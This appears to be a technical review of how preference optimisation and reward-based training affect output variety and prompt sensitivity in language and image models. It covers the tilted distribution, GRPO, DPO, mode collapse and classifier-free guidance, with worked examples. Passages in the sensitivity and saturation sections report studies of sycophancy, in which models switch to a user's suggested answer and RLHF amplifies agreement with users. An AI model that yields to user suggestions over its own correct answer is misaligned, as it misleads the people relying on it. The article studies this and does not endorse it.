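# Does preference optimisation make generative models less varied and more sensitive to their input?

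## Output entropy, input sensitivity and preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains a generative model to produce outputs that people prefer, or that a reward model standing in for them scores highly. Developers apply it to language, image and video models, usually after the model has learned from a large collection of text or pictures. Researchers have often found that it makes a model's outputs for any one prompt more alike. Its effect on how outputs change when the prompt changes is less clear. A model that loses variety could follow its prompts more closely or give every user much the same output. Measuring the variety of its outputs for one prompt does not distinguish these outcomes.

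In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) gave the prompt "a dog right of a tie" to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image model, and to a version that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had trained further with rewards in *Flow-GRPO*. Each model generated eight images from the same eight samples of random noise. Most of the original model's images showed a dog wearing a tie. The trained model's images all had nearly the same composition, with the two objects side by side on a plain background and the dog on the right. In a larger run of 32 images, an object detector found the requested arrangement in none of the original model's images and in 29 of the trained model's.

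Zhang and Liu scored 27 prompts with "right of" and 19 with "left of", though they did not swap the words within a single prompt. Where the original model drew both objects, it placed them as asked 21% of the time for either word. The trained model did so 96% of the time for "right of" and 100% for "left of". An object cannot be both left and right of another, so a model that succeeds this often with both words must be changing the placement when the word changes. At the same time, images generated from the same prompt became more similar. Their average distance, which Zhang and Liu computed with the image-recognition network DINOv2, fell from 0.36 to 0.24 over 200 prompts. The rewards came from the object detector and not from people's preferences, so this example is evidence about training on automatically checked rewards, and preference training needs separate evidence.

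### Entropy, sensitivity and mutual information

A conditional generative model takes an input X, such as a prompt, and returns an output Y, such as an image or a passage of text. The same prompt can lead to many outputs, so the model amounts to a probability distribution p(y|x) over outputs for every prompt x. Output entropy measures how widely that distribution spreads for one fixed prompt:

H(Y|X=x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

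The sum runs over all possible outputs. A model that always returns the same image has an entropy of 0 bits, and a model that chooses among eight images with equal probability has an entropy of 3 bits. Averaging this entropy over prompts gives H(Y|X). Nobody can list every possible image, so researchers often use within-prompt diversity instead, which is the average dissimilarity of several samples for one prompt. The DINOv2 distance above is an example.

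Input sensitivity is how much the distribution p(y|x) changes when x changes. Entropy concerns one prompt at a time, whereas sensitivity always involves at least two. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), summarises the dependence over a whole set of prompts. It measures how much an output reveals about which prompt produced it. If the outputs have the same distribution whatever the prompt, mutual information is zero. A simple identity connects it to entropy:

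H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the outputs pooled across all prompts. It therefore includes both the differences between prompts and the randomness within each prompt. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) used the identity to estimate mutual information for language models. They averaged a model's answer distributions over many inputs, took the entropy of that average, and subtracted the average entropy of the separate distributions. On the largest model they studied, prompt templates with high mutual information tended to give accurate answers.

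A small example shows how the quantities differ. Suppose half of all users ask for a dog on the left of a tie and half for a dog on the right. The images differ only in the dog's side and in the background. There are four possible backgrounds, all equally likely when the background varies.

| Behaviour of the model | Output entropy | Mutual information | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side follows the prompt, background varies | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
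| Dog always on the right, background varies | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Side follows the prompt, background never varies | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Dog always on the right, background never varies | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A model moves from the second row to the third when training stops the background from varying and makes the side follow the prompt. Output entropy falls by 2 bits and mutual information rises by 1, as in a simplified version of the dog and tie example. Moving from the first row to the fourth also lowers output entropy by 2 bits, but the output no longer depends on the prompt. The two changes therefore can't be told apart by output entropy alone. Which change a reward tends to produce depends on how the reward varies with the prompt.

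Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, drew the same four-way distinction for the reasoning texts of language-model agents and tracked the mutual information between input and text during training. In the second row, which they call "template collapse", the texts vary even when the input is fixed but hardly depend on it. In the third row, "compressed reasoning", the texts depend closely on the input and are nearly deterministic.

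### Relevant and irrelevant changes

Whether high sensitivity is good depends on which changes to the prompt affect the output. A relevant change is an edit that ought to change the output, such as replacing "left of" with "right of", while an irrelevant change, such as a paraphrase or a new layout, ought to leave it as it was. Sensitivity to relevant changes lets users get what they ask for. Sensitivity to irrelevant changes means that two people who ask for the same thing in different words get different results, and neither can tell which words were responsible.

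Mutual information counts both kinds of dependence. Let M be the meaning of a prompt whose exact wording is X. Since the wording settles the meaning, the total splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(M;Y) + I(X;Y|M)

I(M;Y) measures how much the output depends on the prompt's meaning, and I(X;Y|M) measures how much it further depends on wording among prompts that mean the same thing. A model whose backgrounds changed with every paraphrase could have higher total mutual information than one without this defect. A rise in mutual information is therefore desirable only if the prompts differ in ways that matter.

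*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a test built around this distinction. Each item has three sentences: an original such as "a mouse chasing a cat", a reordering that changes the meaning, and a reordering or light rephrasing that keeps it. An image model draws one picture for each sentence, and a multimodal language model rates how well pictures and sentences match. Zhu and colleagues swapped the pictures between sentences and added up the sizes of the resulting changes in rating. Their score is the total for the changed meaning minus the total for the unchanged meaning, with an ideal value of 1. The best of 13 image models scored about 0.2, and the score for relations between objects was 0.07, although the ordinary ratings of picture against sentence were between 0.6 and 0.8. A picture can contain the right animals and be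 rated fairly well even when the word order has almost no effect on it.

Subtracting one sensitivity from the other hides how large each one is. A score of 0.2 could come from a model that is moderately sensitive to meaning and barely sensitive to wording, or from one that is very sensitive to both. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the two separately for models that rate how well a caption fits an image. It reports the average change in the rating when the caption is paraphrased, which should be small. For captions with an altered object, colour or number, it reports the average drop in the rating and the share of cases in which the true caption is rated higher, where 0.5 is chance.

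Irrelevant changes to a language model's input can do more damage than its overall accuracy suggests. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines context unrelated to the task, which can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. These changes offset each other in the average, so accuracy can stay nearly level while many individual answers change.

### Three measures of sensitivity

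Suppose a language model would answer C to a multiple-choice question, but the user adds the sentence "I think the answer is B". Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the effect of such sentences on 13 open models in two ways. The first measure, the "push", was how much the added sentence reduced log p(C) − log p(B), the log-odds of the model's original answer over the suggested one. The second was whether the model's answer changed to B.

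B can become the answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. The rate of changed answers therefore depends on both the strength of the suggestion and the size of the original lead. Training that widens the leads will lower this rate even if suggestions move the log-odds as far as before, so Yao and colleagues compared suggestions within groups of questions with similar leads. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a related pattern in eleven frontier models, with effects several times larger on items near a model's decision boundary. In the most affected models, though, items answered with certainty still accounted for about half of the total effect.

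Wang and colleagues estimated the remaining measure, mutual information, for long texts by taking a text the model had produced for one prompt and computing its probability under every other prompt in the batch. If the text is no more probable under its true prompt than under the others, it carries no information about that prompt.

The three measures can give conflicting results even on a question with only two possible answers. In the invented cases below, half the prompts contain the user's suggestion. The log-odds use natural logarithms.

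| Probability of the original answer, without and with the suggestion | Change in log-odds | Chosen answer changes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.81 | yes | 0.029 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 2.40 | no | 0.032 bits |
| 0.9999 and 0.999 | 2.30 | no | 0.0003 bits |

Log-odds depend on ratios, so a suggested answer whose probability rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 counts as a large change, though hardly any user would see it. The chosen answer changes only when the probability crosses the boundary, so this measure does not detect the second case, in which one user in ten now gets the other answer. Mutual information depends on how often the outputs differ, and is nearly equal in the first two cases. These differences between the measures matter for preference optimisation because training often pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. A model that went from the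 first row to the third would become almost three times as sensitive in log-odds, but far less sensitive by either of the other measures.

### How developers train the models

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model answered George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

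Lambert divides the training that follows into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts with good responses, and it learns to use their format and follow instructions. For preference fine-tuning, people choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score r. In the usual form, the predicted probability that people choose output 1 over output 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), which depends only on the difference between the scores.

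Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the generative model. The model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the model as it was before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The weight β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a small β means strong optimisation. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes RLHF as "fiddly" and lists mode collapse, a severe loss of variety, among its documented failures.

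In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the model directly on the pairs of outputs that people compared, without a reward model. For each pair, the update raises the log-odds of the chosen output over the rejected one, relative to the same log-odds under the reference model. DPO is simpler to run and has become a standard choice for models with downloadable weights.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm like PPO, but it scores each output relative to others for the same prompt. The score is the output's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 6 of 24 outputs get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the successes more probable and the failures less so. If all 24 fail equally, every score is zero and the group provides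 no training signal about the task.

The choice of algorithm is separate from the source of the reward. In training on verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces human judgement, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Liu and colleagues used GRPO on the same image model with verifiable rewards and with a reward learned from human preferences. The verifiable rewards came from an object detector that checked counts, colours and positions, or from a text reader that compared the lettering in the image with the words the prompt asked for. One run instead used PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images, and only that run is preference optimisation.

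### From noise and a prompt to an image

Diffusion and flow models produce an image by removing noise step by step. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) sets out the scheme for a recent model. During training, the developers take a real image x₀ and a sample of random noise ε, and mix them:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. A neural network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts with fresh noise at t = 1 and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction until it reaches t = 0. The prompt influences the direction of every step.

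In the standard sampler for flow models, only the starting noise is random, so the same noise and prompt always give the same image. This allowed Zhang and Liu to compare two models image by image. Reinforcement learning needs more randomness because it works by trying alternatives. Liu and colleagues therefore added a set amount of noise at each step during training, in a way that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged.

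A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so training can directly change the entropy of that distribution. In a flow model, the distribution of the starting noise never changes. As Zhang and Liu point out, training changes only the map from noise to image, and it can make many different noise samples produce almost the same image, which lowers output entropy.

### Conditional Vendi: diversity from prompts and from the model

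An image model gives no simple list of probabilities from which to compute entropy, so researchers have to estimate its diversity from samples. They often use the Vendi score, which is based on a matrix of similarities between every pair of n outputs, where identical outputs have a similarity of 1. The eigenvalues of this matrix, divided by n, add up to 1, so their entropy can be calculated as if they were probabilities. The exponential of that entropy is the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct outputs. It is 1 if all the outputs are identical and n if the similarity between any two is 0.

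Applied to outputs from many prompts, the score mixes the variety of the prompts with the variety that the model adds. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separate them with a second table, which holds the similarities between the prompts. Write K_Y for the table of outputs, K_X for the table of prompts, and K_Y∘K_X for the table that results from multiplying them entry by entry. In this product, two samples count as similar only if both their outputs and their prompts are similar. The definition is

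Conditional-Vendi = exp[H(K_Y∘K_X / n) − H(K_X / n)]

Subtracting the entropy of the prompts leaves the diversity that the prompts do not account for. A companion score, Information-Vendi, corresponds to mutual information. Multiplying it by the score for the remaining diversity gives the ordinary Vendi score. This is the entropy identity with multiplication in place of addition, because the scores are exponentials.

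Jalali and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of up to ten kinds of animal from the image model Stable Diffusion XL. In one set the prompts mentioned only "an animal", and in the other they named the species. The ordinary Vendi score rose in both sets as the number of species grew. Conditional-Vendi rose clearly only when the prompts left the species open, because the variety then came from the model rather than the prompts. For short stories by the language model Llama 2, Conditional-Vendi rose from 45.4 to 49.6 as the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, increased from 0.4 to 1.3.

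The method compares outputs across similar prompts, so it does not need several samples for each prompt, but it does need a great many samples overall. In tests by Jalali and colleagues, the full score had not settled at 25,000 samples, while an approximation that keeps only the largest eigenvalues settled by about 15,000. Both versions also depend on the network that supplies the similarities. If a difference between two images, such as which side of a tie the dog is on, barely affects those similarities, it will barely affect Conditional-Vendi or Information-Vendi either.

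## What a KL-regularised reward does to entropy and to sensitivity

Preference optimisation and training on verifiable rewards often share one objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For each prompt, a single distribution over outputs maximises this objective. Its formula is simple, but nobody can compute the distribution for a real model because that requires a sum over every possible output. We can still use the formula to work out how output entropy and input sensitivity should change as optimisation becomes stronger.

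### The tilted distribution

Write r(x,y) for the reward that output y receives for prompt x, and p_ref(y|x) for the output's probability under the reference model. The best distribution is

p_β(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the tilted distribution, which is the reference distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

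Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take any distribution q over outputs for the prompt x. Writing out the KL divergence between q and the tilted distribution, and rearranging, gives

average reward under q − β KL(q ‖ p_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ p_β)

The term β log Z(x) is the same for every q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when q is the tilted distribution. Maximising the regularised reward is therefore equivalent to matching a target distribution.

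β alone is a poor measure of how strong the optimisation is, because its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards and on the reference model. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β. To show the effect of the reference model, Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and asks which β would make 90% of answers correct. The answer is about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

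### When entropy falls and when it rises

Let L = 1/β, so that L = 0 gives the reference model and a larger L means stronger optimisation. As L grows, the log-probability of each output changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) contains a general identity for such changes: entropy changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance between the log-probabilities and their own rates of change. For the tilted distribution this becomes

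dH/dL = −Cov(log p_β, r)

Since log p_β equals log p_ref + L r − log Z(x), the covariance splits into two parts:

dH/dL = −Cov(log p_ref, r) − L Var(r)

The covariance and variance are taken over outputs drawn from the tilted distribution for a fixed prompt. The variance term can only lower entropy, and its weight grows with L. The effect of the covariance term depends on which outputs have high reward. If those outputs are already likely under the reference model, this term also lowers entropy. If all outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the covariance is zero at every L, so entropy can only fall.

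Entropy rises when the reward favours outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, and does so strongly enough to outweigh the variance term. Suppose the reference model gives output A a probability of 0.9 and output B 0.1, and B's reward is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. At L = 1, the two outputs are equally likely, and entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. At L = 2, B has a probability of 0.9, and entropy has fallen back to 0.47 bits. At L = 3, entropy is below 0.1 bits.

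A rise in entropy can also be permanent. For example, a reference model might give one wrong answer 90% of the time and each of ten right answers 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for any right answer. As β approaches 0, the wrong answer disappears and the ten right ones become equally likely, so entropy rises from 0.8 to 3.3 bits. Entropy usually falls because of the rewards and reference models in common use, not because the objective requires it. A well-trained reference model probably already assigns fairly high probability to good outputs, which would make the covariance positive in most applications.

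The same covariance appears in theories of single training steps. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives an approximate entropy change of −η Cov(log p, A) per step, where η is the learning rate and A is the output's reward relative to a baseline. A reward that increases with the model's own confidence must then lower entropy at each step. But in real training runs, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between this covariance and the measured change in entropy, and it suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than developers use. The formula for dH/dL compares optima, so it avoids this problem but does not describe the path that training takes.

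### What happens when the prompt changes

The log-odds between two outputs A and B follow directly from the tilted distribution, because Z(x) cancels:

log[p_β(A|x) / p_β(B|x)] = log[p_ref(A|x) / p_ref(B|x)] + L [r(x,A) − r(x,B)]

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this relation to compare outputs for a single prompt. It also gives the effect of changing the prompt. Call r(x,A) − r(x,B) the reward gap, write the relation once for each of two prompts, and subtract:

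change in log-odds = reference model's change + L × change in the reward gap

Some rewards, such as a score for sharp images or polite wording, may not depend on the prompt. The reward gap between A and B is then the same for both prompts, so log-odds sensitivity does not change at any β, though entropy will usually still fall. If the reward ranks A above B for one prompt and B above A for the other, the gap changes sign, and L multiplies the change. Sensitivity rises when the gap moves in the same direction as the reference model's log-odds. When the gap moves in the opposite direction, training first cancels the reference model's sensitivity and then reverses it. A reward for keeping a correct answer after the user has suggested a wrong one would have this effect.

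We can test a prediction of these results on real models. A reward that ignores the prompt should reduce variety without making the log-odds more sensitive to the prompt, whereas a reward that ranks outputs differently for different prompts can both reduce variety and increase that sensitivity.

The factor L applies equally to relevant and irrelevant changes. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If a paraphrase widens the reward gap by only 0.01, the log-odds in the tilted distribution rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Small quirks in how a reward model responds to wording could therefore make the optimum very sensitive to it.

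### A worked example

Suppose two prompts are equally likely. The reference model returns output A with probability 0.6 for the first prompt and 0.4 for the second, and otherwise returns B. Averaged over both prompts, each output has probability 0.5.

The first example is a reward of 2 log[p(y|x)/p(y)], where p(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the output and p(y) is its average over prompts. This reward is high for outputs more typical of the given prompt than of prompts in general, and classifier-free guidance is a tilt of the same form. For the first prompt, A receives 2 log 1.2 and B receives 2 log 0.8. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1.2² = 0.864 for A and 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.256 for B, so A's probability is 0.864/1.12, or 0.77. For the second prompt, A's probability is 0.23.

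The alternative is a reward that is 3 points higher for A than for B whatever the prompt, so it adds 3 to the log-odds of A in both cases. The last row of the table shows the result of adding the two rewards.

| Reward, with β = 1 | Probability of A for each prompt | Output entropy | Mutual information | Change in log-odds between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits | 0.81 |
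| Depends on the prompt | 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.78 bits | 0.22 bits | 2.43 |
| Bonus for A, blind to the prompt | 0.97 and 0.93 | 0.28 bits | 0.005 bits | 0.81 |
| Both together | 0.99 and 0.86 | 0.35 bits | 0.05 bits | 2.43 |

Every reward in the table lowers output entropy. But mutual information rises about eightfold with the prompt-dependent reward and falls to about a sixth of its original value with the blind bonus. The blind bonus leaves log-odds sensitivity at 0.81, as predicted, but users would see A almost every time.

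The last row is probably closest to practice, because people tend to like some outputs for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In that row, log-odds sensitivity has tripled, but mutual information is only slightly above its starting value, and A is the more likely output for both prompts. A user who saw only the most likely output would conclude that the model had stopped responding to the prompt.

The same calculation works for images, which vary continuously. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) derives the tilted distribution for outputs that form bell-shaped clusters, with a reward equal to minus the squared distance from a target point. If a cluster has variance σ² and β = 2σ², the variance halves and the centre moves halfway to the target. With this β, if two prompts have one such cluster each and the reward has the same target for both, the distance between the centres halves, while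 the width of each cluster shrinks by only 29%. The clusters therefore overlap more than before, and it is harder to tell from an image which prompt produced it, although the log-odds between any two particular images remain exactly as sensitive to the prompt. If each prompt had its own target, the centres could move apart.

### Saturation

Saturation means that a shift in log-odds barely changes a probability that is already close to 0 or 1, as the example of a user's suggestion showed. A small log-odds shift of δ changes a probability p by about p(1−p)δ. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when two outputs each have a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 when one of them has a probability of 0.99.

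*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) finds the same factor in a theorem that links how much more a model agrees with users after training to the covariance between agreement and reward. It concludes that training barely shifts a reference model that is confident in its own knowledge. That holds for moderate optimisation, but the shift in log-odds is the reward gap divided by β, so a small enough β can overcome any finite lead in log-odds.

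Strong training makes a model more sensitive to its input near a tie and less sensitive away from one, where its probabilities saturate. Let u be the reference model's log-odds for A over B on a given prompt, and suppose the reward gap is proportional to u and large enough for training to turn u into 10u. An edit that moves u from −0.2 to 0.2 changes the probability of A from 0.45 to 0.55 in the reference model, but from 0.12 to 0.88 in the trained one. An edit of the same size, from u = 1 to u = 1.4, changes it from 0.73 to 0.80 in the reference model, while in the trained model it stays above 0.9999. Researchers could find that training had made this model more or less sensitive, depending on how many of their test prompts lie near a tie.

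A reward that ignores the prompt adds a constant b to the log-odds. This moves the tie to prompts where u = −b, but does not make the response there any steeper. If users rarely write such prompts, the trained model will seem insensitive to its input almost everywhere.

### Targets that are already narrow

A model can lose variety for two reasons. The tilted distribution may be narrow, so that even perfect training would produce a model with little variety, or the distribution may be varied but training may fail to reach it.

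GX-Chen and colleagues argue that with common settings the target is often narrow. One reason is that the formula's exponential turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability when β is small. In one of their simulations, two good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model found the lower-reward output about 6.7 times as likely. The two should be equally probable at a β of about 0.13. As predicted, the lower-reward output dominated at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10. In such a case β mainly determines which output dominates, and only a narrow range of values keeps both.

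If A and B both receive a reward of 1, the gap is zero, so their probability ratio in the target is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Reducing β makes wrong answers less likely, but a correct answer that was rare compared with another correct answer stays equally rare compared with it.

To test this on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. In most runs this was 1, which was more likely under the reference model. Their remedy raises the reward of the rarer good outputs by β times the difference in log-probability, so that all good outputs are equally likely in the target distribution. With this change, many runs produced both numbers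 about equally often.

The experiment supports the claim that the objective favours common answers, but it also suggests that training had effects beyond those of the objective. The optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can produce a single number only if the reference model was already extremely lopsided. It can never favour 2, so a run that settled on 2 must have missed the optimum.

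GX-Chen and colleagues also tested preference optimisation itself, using GRPO and a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on conversations. The effect on variety depended on the measure. In answers to creative questions, diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while diversity of word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The number of functionally distinct answers hardly changed.

### Training that misses the target

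A neural network cannot represent every possible distribution, and when it cannot represent the target, training may push it towards a much narrower distribution. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, gives an exact result for a simple case in which the target is a mixture of separate clusters and the model can produce only one of them. If the chosen cluster has weight w in the target, the KL divergence from the target is −log w. The best choice is therefore the heaviest cluster, and leaving out the others adds nothing further to the divergence. A model that could represent the whole mixture would reduce the divergence to zero by including every cluster.

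Dymetman applies this idea to small β, where even a slight advantage in average reward outweighs a large difference in KL divergence. The model therefore moves to the distribution with the highest average reward among those it can represent. A language model can easily memorise one correct answer word by word, but spreading probability over all correct answers in the right proportions is much harder because the choices at every position must fit together.

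Dymetman's demonstration uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model generates each symbol based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first symbol when generating the third. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 0.1 it produced 000 alone 97% of the time. The ideal target has an entropy of about 2.9 bits, but the trained model's entropy fell below 0.1 bits at the smallest β.

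When Dymetman let the model look at both earlier symbols, it could represent the target exactly, but training with a small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The limits of the model family are therefore not the only cause. Dymetman presents the argument about those limits as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee.

A limited family can also lose the connection between output and prompt. In the extreme case, a model cannot distinguish the two prompts in the worked example and must use one distribution for both. Only the average of the two reward gaps then affects the result. The prompt-dependent reward has gaps of equal size and opposite sign, so it cancels out, while the prompt-blind bonus for A keeps its full strength. Real models can distinguish their prompts, but the calculation suggests that the prompt-blind part of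 a reward is easier to learn than the rest.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes mode collapse to the training updates. In its simplified model of training without a KL penalty, the update to an output's score is its advantage (its reward minus the average) multiplied by its current probability. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, wrong answers account for the other 0.5, and only correct answers receive a reward, which is 1. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, but their updates are 0.15 and 0.10, so the more common answer pulls ahead even though the rewards are equal. In an experiment on a grid with several equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one of them despite an added incentive for entropy. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred led the model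 to cover all of them.

A KL penalty opposes this drift by pulling the ratio back towards the reference model's, but the pull is weak when β is small. The penalty may also differ from the one the developers intended. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) that computing the divergence exactly would require summing over all possible texts, so training programs estimate it from samples. An estimate can be right on average and still change the model in the wrong direction. Adding one common estimate directly to the training loss has no effect on average, and the version in GRPO does not optimise the intended objective. In tests on mathematical problems, Shah and colleagues obtained better models by subtracting a suitable estimate from the reward.

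The prediction about sensitivity depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect reverse that order, penalising KL(reference model ‖ trained model). The optimum is then β p_ref(y|x)/(Λ − r), where Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because Λ differs between prompts, even a reward that ignores the prompt can change log-odds sensitivity. In the worked example, the bonus of 3 for A would reduce that sensitivity from 0.81 to 0.53.

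Researchers disagree about which of these explanations matters most. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the divergence. KL(trained model ‖ target) penalises a model for producing outputs outside the target but barely penalises it for omitting parts of the target. They trained a language model to write proofs in Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically, and varied the divergence while keeping the target fixed. Models trained with divergences closer to KL(target ‖ trained model) solved the most problems within 256 attempts but were somewhat less successful on a single attempt. GX-Chen and colleagues respond to the general argument about direction by arguing that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same target with either divergence.

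Whether a loss of variety comes from the target or from imperfect training depends partly on the type of reward. A learned reward model gives different scores to outputs that are almost equally good, so with a small β the target is narrow and even perfect training would reduce variety. When all correct answers receive the same reward, the target keeps the reference model's proportions among them. If the reference model produced several correct answers about equally often and the trained model produces only one, training must have missed the target. The proof experiment uses this second type of reward, so it is weaker evidence about preference optimisation.

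### What full support does and does not guarantee

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty rules out collapse altogether. They train one model to write deceptive errors and another to detect them. Because an exponential is always positive, they reason, the tilted distribution gives every output some probability (has full support) if the reference model does. They conclude that the error-writing model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

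The mathematics is correct and gives a useful bound. If the rewards for a prompt all lie within a range R, every output keeps at least a fraction e^(−R/β) of its original probability. When β equals R, that fraction is 37%, so no output can become far rarer than it was. When β is a tenth of R, the guaranteed fraction is about 1 in 22,000, and at a thousandth of R it is too small to matter in practice. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty approaches zero. Some developers omit the penalty, which removes the bound.

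Full support also doesn't distinguish a varied model from a collapsed one. Standard language models have full support before and after training, because they give every possible text a probability above zero. Dymetman's three-symbol model still had it when it produced 000 in 99.6% of cases. A model can have full support even if its output doesn't depend on the prompt. In the worked example, the model trained with the blind bonus gives both outputs a positive probability for both prompts, but its outputs carry almost no information about which prompt it received.

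## Classifier-free guidance and the training methods that imitate it

Text-to-image models normally generate with classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that amplifies the difference between a model's predictions with and without the prompt. Ho and Salimans introduced it in 2022. It uses no human preferences and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but its target is a tilted distribution, as in KL-regularised training. Its implicit reward depends on the prompt by construction, so it is the clearest case of output entropy falling while input sensitivity rises. Several training methods are designed to build the same effect into a model's weights.

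### The formula and its target

During training, developers leave out the prompt for a small share of the examples, often about 10%. One network thus learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each sampling step, the sampler makes both predictions and combines them:

guided prediction = (1 + s) × prediction with the prompt − s × prediction without it

Ordinary sampling has s = 0. Many developers quote w = 1 + s instead, so w = 3 corresponds to s = 2.

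A noise prediction shows in which direction a noisy image would become more probable. It is proportional to the gradient of a log-probability, so adding predictions amounts to multiplying probabilities. The combined prediction therefore points towards the distribution

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^(1+s) p(y)^(−s)

where p(y|x) is the model's distribution for the prompt and p(y) its distribution without one. The right-hand side equals p(y|x) exp(s log[p(y|x)/p(y)]). This is a tilted distribution whose reference model is the ordinary conditional model, with a reward of log[p(y|x)/p(y)] and β = 1/s. By Bayes' rule, the reward also equals log p(x|y) − log p(x). For a given prompt the second term is constant, so the reward is highest for outputs from which the prompt is easiest to guess.

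The log-odds of output A over output B in this distribution are

(1 + s) log[p(A|x)/p(B|x)] − s log[p(A)/p(B)]

The last term does not contain the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two prompts. The change in log-odds is therefore exactly 1 + s times the change in the unguided model. The prompt-dependent reward in the earlier two-prompt example was guidance with s = 2, so it tripled the log-odds response. Guidance can only amplify the reference model's response to a change in the prompt, whether that change is relevant or just a paraphrase. A learned reward can also cancel or reverse the response.

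To illustrate the effect on variety, suppose the images for each prompt vary along one dimension and follow a bell curve with variance 1. The centres of these curves also follow a bell curve, with variance 3, so the images pooled over all prompts have variance 4. With s = 2, the variance for each prompt falls to 0.4, and the centres move 20% further from the overall average. Output entropy for each prompt falls by 0.66 bits, while mutual information between prompt and image rises from 1 bit to about 1.8.

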